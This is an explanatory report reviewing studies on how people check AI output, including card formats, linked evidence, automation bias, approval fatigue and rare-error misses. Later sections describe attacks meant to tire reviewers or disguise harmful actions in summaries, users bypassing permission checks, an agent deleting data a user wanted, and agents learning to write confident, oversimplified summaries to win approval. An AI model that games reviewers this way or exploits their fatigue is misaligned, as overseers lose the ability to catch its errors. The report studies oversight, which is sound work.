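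The fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, while individual paid raters correctly judged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. The researchers used these 280 sentences, where people had the most to add, to compare the accuracy of separate groups of raters who saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

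| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

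(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in that row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but the detailed statistics use 67.3%.)

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Quotes without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Even then, the quotes may have been useful, since an AI can find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

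However, every form of help, including quotes, slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them the most. The accuracy gain also disappeared with practice. In a later round, more experienced raters from the same pool reached 74.1% on these sentences without help, and quotes made no significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A teacher who checks one trip plan a year is probably more like the inexperienced raters.

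Letting the AI's verdict stand on the other 85% of sentences did reduce human work. When raters with quotes judged only the 280 uncertain sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters worked without help. Part of that difference may come from practice, because the researchers had let earlier participants return. They also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

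This division of labour depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, but repeated runs can all produce the same mistake, as with the resident rate.

### Checking an agent's work in steps

A reviewer can also check the work in pieces while the agent is doing it. PISTA, the spreadsheet agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, pauses when it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups the small operations behind each change into one step. For each step, the reviewer sees an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, and can ask a question or make a correction. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

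If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can read the formula instead of inspecting 500 highlighted cells. In what the researchers call a "semantic diff", the interface shows the operation that caused a set of changes instead of listing every change. For the trip plan, it would show the single rule "price every pupil as a state resident" instead of 50 separate ticket prices.

Sixteen people with Excel experience each did one task with PISTA and another with the same agent stripped of these features.

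| | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Average length of an instruction | 28 words | 13 words |
| Relevant points in users' explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

People understood the work better with PISTA and could correct it with shorter instructions, but their results were hardly any better. Only six of the 16 participants used the formula view, the feature that shortens checking the most. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". This is worrying because people using PISTA completed only about half of the subtasks.

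The researchers conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it works, because better review afterwards isn't enough. The interviews give this some support, since several participants said PISTA had revealed discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. But taking part means staying with the agent, and a teacher who wants to hand over the planning while they teach a lesson can't approve each step.

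### From overview to detail

Reviewers could instead look closely only where something seems wrong. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for this, designed for food scientists. The system answers questions using FoodAtlas, a database of relationships extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. These relationships include which foods contain a chemical and which diseases are associated with it.

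VArify shows a summary of the evidence first, and the answer appears only after the user ticks a box to confirm that she has reviewed it. A map beside the summary shows foods, chemicals and diseases in broad groups. She can open a group, select one relationship and read the sentence it came from.

The researchers put the evidence first because of an earlier test in which five students used an ordinary chat window beside tables of evidence. The students tended to read the answer first, then look for table rows that matched it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

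Six food scientists then tried VArify. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source sentence showed that scientists had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment. The same participant also wondered why the system had found so few foods relevant to heart disease. It had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition, and gave a fuller answer after the participant corrected the term.

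In both cases, a specialist knew enough to notice something odd in the overview. A $12 ticket would not look odd to a teacher. Lee and colleagues describe a similar limit: if the system hasn't retrieved a fact and the user doesn't already know it, the user can't tell from the screen that it is missing. They also warn that the opening summary, which a language model writes, could influence what people check.

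The delay before the answer also had problems. Two of the six participants sometimes overlooked the tick box, and one of them found the sequence confusing.

The study had no comparison group and did not measure time, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the design reduces the work of checking or only shifts it to other steps. That would depend on how often people find something to investigate. If the teacher needs one minute for an overview of the trip plan and two minutes for each closer look, ten closer looks would take as long as the 21-minute full review. With fewer than ten, she saves time but may still miss errors that look normal in the overview.

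### Making the full text faster to skim

A designer can keep all the text on the page instead of putting most of it behind links, and make the important words stand out. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) presents GP-TSM, a method that does this by printing less important words in lighter shades of grey.

The method works on one paragraph at a time:

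1. GPT-4 deletes words that add little to the meaning. It does this eight times, producing eight shortened versions.
2. Software removes any words the model added and restores any it changed.
3. The software scores each version on how well it keeps the meaning, how close it is to a target length, how little the model reworded it and how grammatical it is. It keeps the best version.
4. The process repeats on that version until the model finds nothing more to delete.

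Words deleted in the first round appear in the lightest grey, and words that survive every round stay black. The black words form complete sentences on their own, and even the lightest words remain legible.

Gu and colleagues tested GP-TSM with 18 people, who answered four questions on each of three passages from practice tests for graduate school. They averaged 8 minutes 7 seconds per passage with GP-TSM, compared with 9 minutes 15 seconds with plain text, and answered more questions correctly. When the researchers instead dimmed words simply because they were common, people averaged 9 minutes 30 seconds and scored lower than with plain text, so dimming the wrong words can slow readers and lower their scores.

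A 12% saving would cut the 13 minutes needed to read the trip plan to about 11 and a half. Even this estimate is uncertain. The experiment's passage of about 450 words takes only two minutes to read once, so participants must have spent most of the nine minutes answering questions and rereading. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much faster people would read a long plan from start to finish.

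If the teacher reads only the black words, she takes much the same risk as with cards. A model might well grey out "state-resident" in "the state-resident rate of $12", because the sentence seems to mean almost the same without it. Unlike a summary, though, the greyed text keeps the word on the page, where she may see it. The experiment measured comprehension, not whether readers notice mistakes in the grey text.

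An earlier version had a slider that hid the lighter words completely. People scored better with it than with plain text but were not significantly faster. Gu and colleagues left the slider out of the final design, partly because readers can't notice hidden words.

### Noticing, judging and recovering

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) develops this idea into a general framework. An interface is "AI-resilient" if it helps people cope with AI choices that are wrong in general or wrong for them in particular. People must notice a choice and have enough context to judge it before they can recover by rejecting or changing it. Design guidelines often concentrate on recovery, but a teacher who thinks the tickets are fine won't use a button for cancelling them.

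In one of their examples, Glassman searched Google for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. An AI-generated answer gave rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35. A second answer further down the page seemed to confirm these figures, but both answers had come from the same website. The figures were accurate, but when she followed the link, she found that they covered only women using assisted reproduction, so they did not answer her question. The linked page also gave an even higher rate for younger women, which both answers had left out.

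She also searched for the recommended dose of folate during pregnancy. Two answers differed by a factor of ten, so she opened both sources and learned that the larger dose was for higher-risk pregnancies. The answers about twins had agreed, so there was no sign of a problem on the results page.

The link in the twins example worked well because it opened the page at the relevant passage, with the missing context close by. A tool that showed only the shortest passage containing the figures might have hidden the problem. Even the link showed only the text near the highlight, and Glassman would have had to read the entire page to find everything the answers had omitted.

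The framework also divides what this report calls noticing into two parts:

**noticing = chance of spotting the choice × chance of then judging it correctly**

Suppose the teacher spots the resident rate 70% of the time, and has the context to recognise it as wrong in 80% of those cases. She then notices the error 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). Putting the word "resident" at the start of the card could raise the 70% figure. A link to the price page can raise only the 80% figure, and only if she opens it.

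### A link, a longer card or the whole document

The time a link saves depends on how often people would open it. Adding the non-resident price to the ticket card adds about 15 words, which take four seconds to read. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to open the price page and find that price. If the teacher opens the link more than one time in ten, the longer card saves time on average. If she opens it less often, the link is quicker, but she will usually miss the information. The second price therefore belongs on the card, especially since readers often leave links unopened.

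A link is better for evidence that a reader needs only if she has a doubt, such as the full price page or the coach company's terms. This material is long, most readers won't need it, and the original is more reliable than the extractor's paraphrase. The link should open at the relevant line, with enough surrounding text to show what the line applies to.

Even with good links, the teacher can miss problems. The tour has no card, so no link leads to its staircase. She will spot a clash between lunch and the coach only if she reads the timetable as a whole. She should also read the whole letter to parents before sending it, because she can't judge its wording from a summary.

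To check the letter or the timetable, she can go straight to that part of the plan. An omitted choice could be anywhere, so she has to read all 3,000 words to look for one. On the earlier assumptions, this is worth her time when a missed error would cost more than $2,000. Dimming the less important words may make the reading a little faster while keeping the staircase on the page.

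## What experiments on short and long formats found

The $2,000 threshold for the trip plan depends on assumptions about how many wrong choices the teacher catches with cards and with the full text. Researchers have made similar comparisons for privacy policies and consent forms, and more recently for AI output. People usually finished sooner with a shorter or better organised format, but they were sometimes more accurate and sometimes less.

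### Three formats for a privacy policy

A privacy policy, like the trip plan, is a long document with a few facts that a given reader would care about. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) gave 749 people one policy each and asked them four questions about it. The policies came from six companies, and the researchers changed each company's name to "Acme".

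Some participants read the company's ordinary prose, which ran from 928 words to 6,329. Others saw a one-screen summary with standard headings and a link to the full policy. The rest saw a standardised report that a program called Privacy Finder generates from a form the company fills in. The table gives the share who answered correctly and the average time they took. (Some of these averages combine the paper's results for individual companies.)

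| Question | Full prose | Linked summary | Standardised report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 94%, 2.5 min | 78%, 2.3 min | 95%, 2.1 min |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 56%, 5.4 min | 47%, 4.0 min | 75%, 4.2 min |
| Can the company share your email address with marketers? | 61%, 5.3 min | 57%, 4.8 min | 60%, 5.4 min |
| Can it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 39%, 8.2 min | 28%, 5.7 min | 61%, 5.5 min |

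Readers of the linked summary answered every question faster but less accurately than readers of the prose, although the differences on email sharing were not statistically significant. On telemarketing, they scored below the 33% expected from guessing among "yes", "no" and "does not say".

Part of the gap between the summary and the prose comes from comparing different companies, because only three of the six had a linked summary. For those three, 35% of people answered the telemarketing question correctly with prose, 28% with the summary and 67% with the standardised report. With about 160 people in each group, the seven-point difference between prose and summary could be due to chance, but the report's lead is too large for that. Whether the formats differ significantly on this question also depends on whether "does not say" counts as correct where a policy only implies the answer.

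Readers did not seem to realize that they had missed something. They rated the linked summary easiest to understand, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 4.4 for each of the other formats, and were about equally confident with all three. McDonald and colleagues infer from the wrong answers that few people went on to the full policy.

### Free summaries and required fields

Of the two alternatives to prose, only Privacy Finder requires the company to state whether it telemarkets. The linked summary has fixed headings, but the company chooses what to write under them and can leave telemarketing out. One company's prose mentioned only "marketing purposes", but its Privacy Finder report listed marketing by telephone. With that report, 82% of participants answered correctly in 3.2 minutes, compared with 42% in 7.6 minutes with the prose.

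A free-form summary works well when its author happens to include the fact readers need. One company's summary contained the link for leaving the mailing list, and 92% of readers found it in 2.2 minutes. Readers of the full prose were about as accurate but took a minute longer. Another company's summary offered the same option under the words "Web form", without explaining what the form was for, and only 18% of readers answered correctly.

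Brevity does not explain the standardised report's success. For the company with the shortest policy, the report was 1,843 words long and the prose 928, yet 55% of participants answered the telemarketing question correctly with the report and 26% with the prose. McDonald and colleagues showed the reports fully expanded because people in earlier tests had rarely opened the details.

Required fields have limits. The report did no better than prose on email sharing because its field described the recipients as companies with similar privacy policies, and readers still had to work out whether those companies might send marketing. Authors also kept some influence through optional text. Readers scored 51% on the mailing-list question with one company's report and 79% with another's, although the two companies had identical practices. The report with the higher score included an extra link at the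 very end.

For the trip plan, a ticket card could have a required field for who qualifies for the price, and an activity card could have one for who might be unable to take part. The extractor would then have to enter "state residents" in the first field and mention the staircase in the second. Fields like these suit recurring tasks, such as school trips, where people know from experience what tends to go wrong. They are less useful for a request nobody has made before.

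### A card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a card with fixed headings to a long report, both describing the risks and benefits of an AI system. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant read about one supermarket system on a card and another in a report, and after each reading wrote an email recommending or opposing the system. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

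| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Email quality with report (out of 5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Usability of report (out of 100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

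Using the card cut the total time, including writing, by 17% to 25%. The emails were also better, according to two of the researchers, who rated them without knowing which format each writer had used.

However, email quality doesn't measure accuracy, since there was no right answer for either system and the researchers planted no errors. Emails got the top mark if they made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations. These topics are close to the card's headings, so the card may have helped partly by giving people an outline for the email.

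The card also left out little that mattered, because the researchers designed it carefully and wrote a report with the same content in more detail. An extractor's task of finding five choices in a 3,000-word plan is harder. Even with this card, one developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports, particularly where a company needs evidence that it complies with the law.

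### A clear form that few people read

A short format can also fail even when it states the crucial fact prominently. *User-friendly yet rarely read* (Pearman, Young and Cranor, 2022) studied a consent form for a health insurer's chatbot. The chatbot stored customers' data with Google Cloud, where HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, did not apply.

In the first survey, 761 people who tried to ask the chatbot about an injured ankle first saw a consent form, either the insurer's original or one of two simpler versions. The simplest began with a shaded 38-word box whose last sentence stated that HIPAA did not cover data stored by Google Cloud.

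Afterwards, only 20.9% of participants knew that HIPAA did not always protect their data, and the version of the form made no significant difference. Most people didn't seem to have read even the box, which surprised the researchers. When Pearman and colleagues sent everyone back to read the form carefully, the figure rose to 59.1%. The simpler wording helped this time, with 73.1% and 65.3% answering correctly with the two new versions, compared with 38.8% with the original.

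In the terms used for cards, the box had full coverage of this fact but poor noticing. The fact also mattered to readers' decisions, since the share who said they would use the chatbot fell from 63.1% before rereading to 43.6% afterwards. On the first reading, 94.7% of those given the simplest form found the chatbot easy to reach, compared with 83.6% with the original, so a designer who measured only ease of use would have judged the new form a success.

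Careful reading alone would probably help less than the gain from rereading suggests, because people already knew from the earlier questions what to look for. Rereading also raised the share who wrongly believed that Google Cloud employees could look at their data without further permission from 21.3% to 53.9%, although the simpler forms stated the opposite. Apparently, people who learned that Google held the data assumed that its employees could also look at it.

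### How far consent forms resemble AI review

People shown a consent form want to use the chatbot, and the teacher wants to book the trip, so both have a reason to scroll straight to the button. To both, the important sentence may look like routine detail. But the teacher has more reason to read, because she asked for the plan, can change any part of it, and is responsible for 50 pupils. People shown a consent form can usually only accept or leave, and those in these experiments had little at stake.

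In other ways the teacher's job is harder. McDonald and colleagues gave their participants the question about telemarketing, and most still got it wrong. The teacher has to think of the questions herself, such as whether every pupil is a state resident. A privacy policy is also supposed to be a true account of what the company does, so its reader only has to understand it. The teacher also has to consider that the plan may be wrong about the aquarium or unsuitable for her class.

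The writers' incentives also differ. A company may prefer vague wording about telemarketing, while an extractor usually has no reason to obscure the resident rate, although it can do so by accident. The exact percentages from consent forms are therefore a poor guide to AI review. The habits behind them seem much more likely to carry over, especially answering from the first screen without opening the full document.

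### Experiments that asked people to find errors in AI work

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing cards with the full record of an agent's work. Its tool, VibeTrace, shows a programming agent's run as a series of visual cards linked to the underlying log. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five using the cards and five using the agent's ordinary text log. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it.

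People answered 95% of questions correctly with the cards, taking 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% correctly with the log, taking 99.7 seconds. This is the clearest case of a card format improving both speed and accuracy. But people knew from each question what to look for and had a list of possible answers, so the experiment tested how well they could find specific information, as McDonald and colleagues' did. A reviewer who opens a finished run has no such question. The experiment also used excerpts rather than whole sessions.

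Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, planted errors in AI-written solutions to school maths problems and showed the solutions to 125 students. Each solution had four to seven steps. One group read plain text. The others saw the same steps one at a time with coloured highlights, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram with arrows between the numbers.

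| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three new formats than with plain text, but no format was significantly faster than another. The figures in the first column need careful interpretation because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Marking every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Finding the wrong step is a better test, and on that measure the diagram scored 19 points higher than plain text. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a format leads people to reject good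 work.

Zhou and colleagues rearranged the text but kept every step, so no error could be missed because its step had been left out. The necessary numbers were also on the screen, so anyone who could do the arithmetic could find the mistake, unlike with the resident rate.

Results for longer agent runs are less encouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, reviewers missed errors in long traces, and grouping the steps into summaries shortened the traces but could hide errors. The study also tested a new interface for finding errors. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews this work, the interface improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. Many participants had carried out the task themselves in a browser, so they would have depended less on either display.

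### What people prefer

Tests of generated interfaces usually measure which version people prefer. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each request with a complete web page, including images and interactive parts. Raters preferred the page in 82.8% of comparisons and an ordinary formatted chat answer in 13.9%. They saw finished pages, so their ratings did not reflect the minute or two it can take to generate one.

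Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, found a similar margin, but it shrank under more realistic conditions. On 100 requests written by a language model, raters preferred the generated interface to Claude 3.7's text 84% of the time and to GPT-4o's 69% of the time. When 76 people brought 380 requests of their own, they preferred the interface for 50.8% of them and the chat answer for 41.1%.

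Of the raters' comments that mentioned credibility or professionalism, 86.5% favoured the generated interface, although many raters thought both answers were reasonable. Clear headings and polished formatting apparently made similar advice seem more authoritative. Chen and colleagues warn that this could make people overconfident in answers that contain false information, which is also a risk when designing cards.

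Other studies measure ratings or effort. In *Auto-Slides* (2025), most of 24 researchers preferred AI-generated slides about a scientific paper to a chat about it. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that generated forms cut the average exchange with an agent from 3.4 rounds to 1.2, because people could supply several missing details at once. A form that asked where the pupils lived could prevent errors like the resident-rate one, but the survey did not count errors that users caught.

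Readers' preference for a format doesn't show how well it helps them detect errors, because a reader who has missed a problem has no reason to rate the format lower. McDonald and colleagues' readers found the linked summary easiest but did worst with it. Lee and colleagues found that people trusted ChatGPT charts that looked clear even when the charts contained flaws. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws each. An extractor trained on preferences like these could learn to write cards that look clear whether or not they expose problems.

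### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares how many wrong AI choices reviewers catch from a few cards and from the whole output. The tests of Sidecar and Agentic Path Maps don't either, because they used other baselines.

An experiment that did would need long outputs with known errors. The 100 programming sessions that Sun and colleagues collected are a possible source, because their notes on each session record how critical the disputed decision was and the smallest set of passages that reveals it. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. Researchers could correct the decision in half of the sessions so that reviewers see both good and bad work. The extractor would write its cards without access to the notes, and researchers could then count how many of the wrong decisions had a card.

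They would assign programmers at random to four groups:

- **Full text:** reviewers read everything, with no time limit.
- **Cards alone:** reviewers can't open anything else.
- **Cards with links:** reviewers can open the evidence and the full text.
- **Full text in a hurry:** reviewers have only as long as people typically take with the cards.

The hurried group matters because people who read for only five minutes may miss errors in any format. If the hurried group caught as many errors as the people with cards, the cards would not have helped.

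Every reviewer would receive the same background about the user, with the fact that makes a decision wrong placed among ordinary details. They would accept or reject the work and give a reason, and a rejection for the wrong reason would count as a miss. The researchers would record time, opened links and rejections of good work. They would report catch rates separately for errors with and without a card, to distinguish errors that reviewers failed to notice from errors that the cards didn't cover.

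Such an experiment could be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 60% and 56%, as in the trip-plan example, it would need about 2,400 independent judgments of faulty work in each format. At 21 minutes each, the unhurried full readings alone would take 840 hours. If cards caught only 40%, fewer than 100 judgments per format would be enough, so a small trial could identify the worst designs before anyone paid for a large one.

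## Why reviewers miss what is on the screen

The teacher knows where her pupils live, but she may still read "state-resident" on the ticket card and approve the plan. Specialists make similar mistakes in their own field. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on a standard scale. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

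| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists could see the mammogram, yet even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI erred in 12 of 40 cases, and a real product might err less often, so these percentages don't predict error rates in a hospital. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar pattern in a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without advice.

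### When checking seems worth the effort

People may accept a wrong answer because checking it looks like more trouble than it is worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the error.

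The researchers varied the pay, the maze size and how they showed the path. The effects in the table come from a statistical model and are not percentages. A negative number means people accepted fewer wrong exits, and a range that includes zero means the difference could be due to chance.

| Change | Effect on overreliance | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of an easy one, with no path shown | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
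| Highlighted path added to an easy maze | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Highlighted path added to a medium maze | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Highlighted path added to a hard maze | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, hard maze | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

A highlighted path saves people little work in a 10 by 10 maze, which they can easily solve themselves, but a lot in a 50 by 50 maze. Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" contain the same information, but people have to trace them through the maze, and the directions were no better than showing no path. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

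The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up to reduce their effort. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze with help for less pay and a maze without it for 100 credits, and the researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. People gave up about 19 more credits per maze, or roughly two cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions, so they cared about even small differences in effort.

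The same reasoning gives a rule for when the teacher should check a card:

**check if p × d × L > w × t**

Here p is the chance that the card is wrong and d is the chance that checking reveals the error. As in the earlier cost formula, L is the loss from a miss, w her wage per minute and t the minutes spent. Suppose one card in 25 is wrong, a check reveals 80% of errors, and a miss costs $80. Checking is then worth $2.56 on average. If her wage is $1 a minute, she should make a two-minute check but skip a three-minute one. A design that shortens the check from three minutes to two therefore saves time and leads her to make a check she would have skipped.

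Few people do this calculation, and they care mainly about their own loss. A reviewer at the travel company who never hears about surcharges has much less reason to check than a teacher who must explain a surcharge to parents. This is also a reason to be careful with experiments on paid volunteers, who may have only a few cents at stake.

In the maze tasks, the AI's path was always complete and its mistake always visible, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't know whether the results extend to open-ended work. Effort also doesn't seem to fully explain what happened with the radiologists, who had come to read the mammograms anyway. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own, may be a better explanation.

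### Approving by habit

Repetition can also weaken attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people find it hard to switch to more careful thinking mid-task.

The paper also argues that relying on agents weakens the skills that reviewers need. This argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: as a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when they have to step in. There is still little evidence that relying on AI agents does lasting damage, and some of it comes from users' own reports and early studies of other tasks, such as essay writing.

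The evidence is better for what happens within a single session. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue is a natural explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, although testers who clicked quickly may also have reached more requests. But it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Many may also have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve". (Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check.)

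Careless approvals, like raters' oversights, can distort training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents trained on approvals may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. An extractor trained this way might stop asking where the pupils live, because the question slows teachers down.

Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or to make a harmful action look harmless in a summary.

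### What an approval rate can't show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but they may still be reviewing them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that look suspicious, approves 97%. So does a careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random and probably stops none of the dangerous ones.

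The much higher rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports, citing Anthropic's data, that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than other users do, but also interrupt them more often. They may have stopped reading each request and started watching the whole run. But Anthropic also found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. Some of them probably judged the risk to be low, while others just wanted the requests to stop.

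Mitchell and colleagues suggest more informative signs of fading attention. A company could look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. It could also check whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. These signs are all indirect, since a reviewer can spend two minutes on a card without paying attention to it.

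Asking reviewers how careful they were is probably even less useful. *Designing for Understanding* (Xiao, Wu and Jo, 2026) tracked the eyes of 48 people as they read a 2,000-word privacy policy in one of three layouts. The layouts changed how long people looked at the text, but readers of all three rated their carefulness at about 5 out of 10. They liked the layout with collapsible sections best, although it produced the most fragmented reading.

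### Rare errors

People miss things more often when those things are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first examined this in experiments where people searched images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

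People who miss a rare target have often looked straight at it. In an experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched for a T or an O among 24 similar letters while a camera tracked their eyes. Each target appeared in about one display in ten. Without special help, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 17.8%, and they looked at the other 14.2% without recognising them. These two kinds of miss match the two parts of noticing, spotting and judging.

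Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) deals with people who label data for AI systems, such as images of blood cells that may be abnormal. When abnormal cells are rare, labellers tend to answer "normal" too often. A majority vote can cancel random mistakes, but it can't correct a bias that most of the labellers share.

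Paying somewhat less attention to rare errors may be a sensible use of time. In the rule for checking cards, a lower p makes each check less valuable, even for a reviewer who never gets tired. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI model responds to error rates when it acts as the reviewer. The model checked short financial briefs by looking up lines in company accounts. When told the true error rate, it made more checks as the rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted. The test isn't direct evidence about people, but it suggests that boredom isn't the only reason to check less when errors are rare.

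This means that reviewers may notice a smaller share of the wrong choices shown on cards as agents improve. Suppose the share of trip plans containing a wrong choice falls from one in five to one in twenty, and the trend lowers the share of displayed wrong choices the teacher notices from 70% to 50%. If the cards still show 80% of wrong choices, she catches 40% of them instead of 56%. Out of every 100 plans, she misses 3.0 wrong choices instead of 8.8. The number she misses falls only about threefold, although agents make one-fourth as many wrong choices.

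The drop also changes when cards are worth using. The earlier threshold of $8,000 for agents this reliable was based on an unchanged rate of noticing. The threshold falls to $1,600 if rarity affects only people who read cards, but rises to about $11,200 if it reduces what full-text readers catch by the same proportion. The search experiments used letters and images, not AI-written text, so they can't show which estimate is closer.

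### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems that watch a programming agent, one that asks a person to approve five actions and one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person using the second system is likely to approve a malicious one too. The paper concludes that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

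Cards involve the same trade-off. Adding more cards raises coverage but may make reviewers less likely to notice what each one shows. The figures below are invented to show how the two effects might combine.

| Cards | Coverage | Noticing | Wrong choices caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 80% | 52% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 40% | 38% |

With these numbers, the twenty-card version catches the least, even though it hides almost nothing. A designer who measured only coverage would choose it.

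Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways to reduce requests. Software can check anything that doesn't need judgment, such as whether the coach has enough seats. Developers can define what an agent may do without approval. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work and present it all at once, so that the teacher approves the lunch booking and the coach time together and may notice that they clash.

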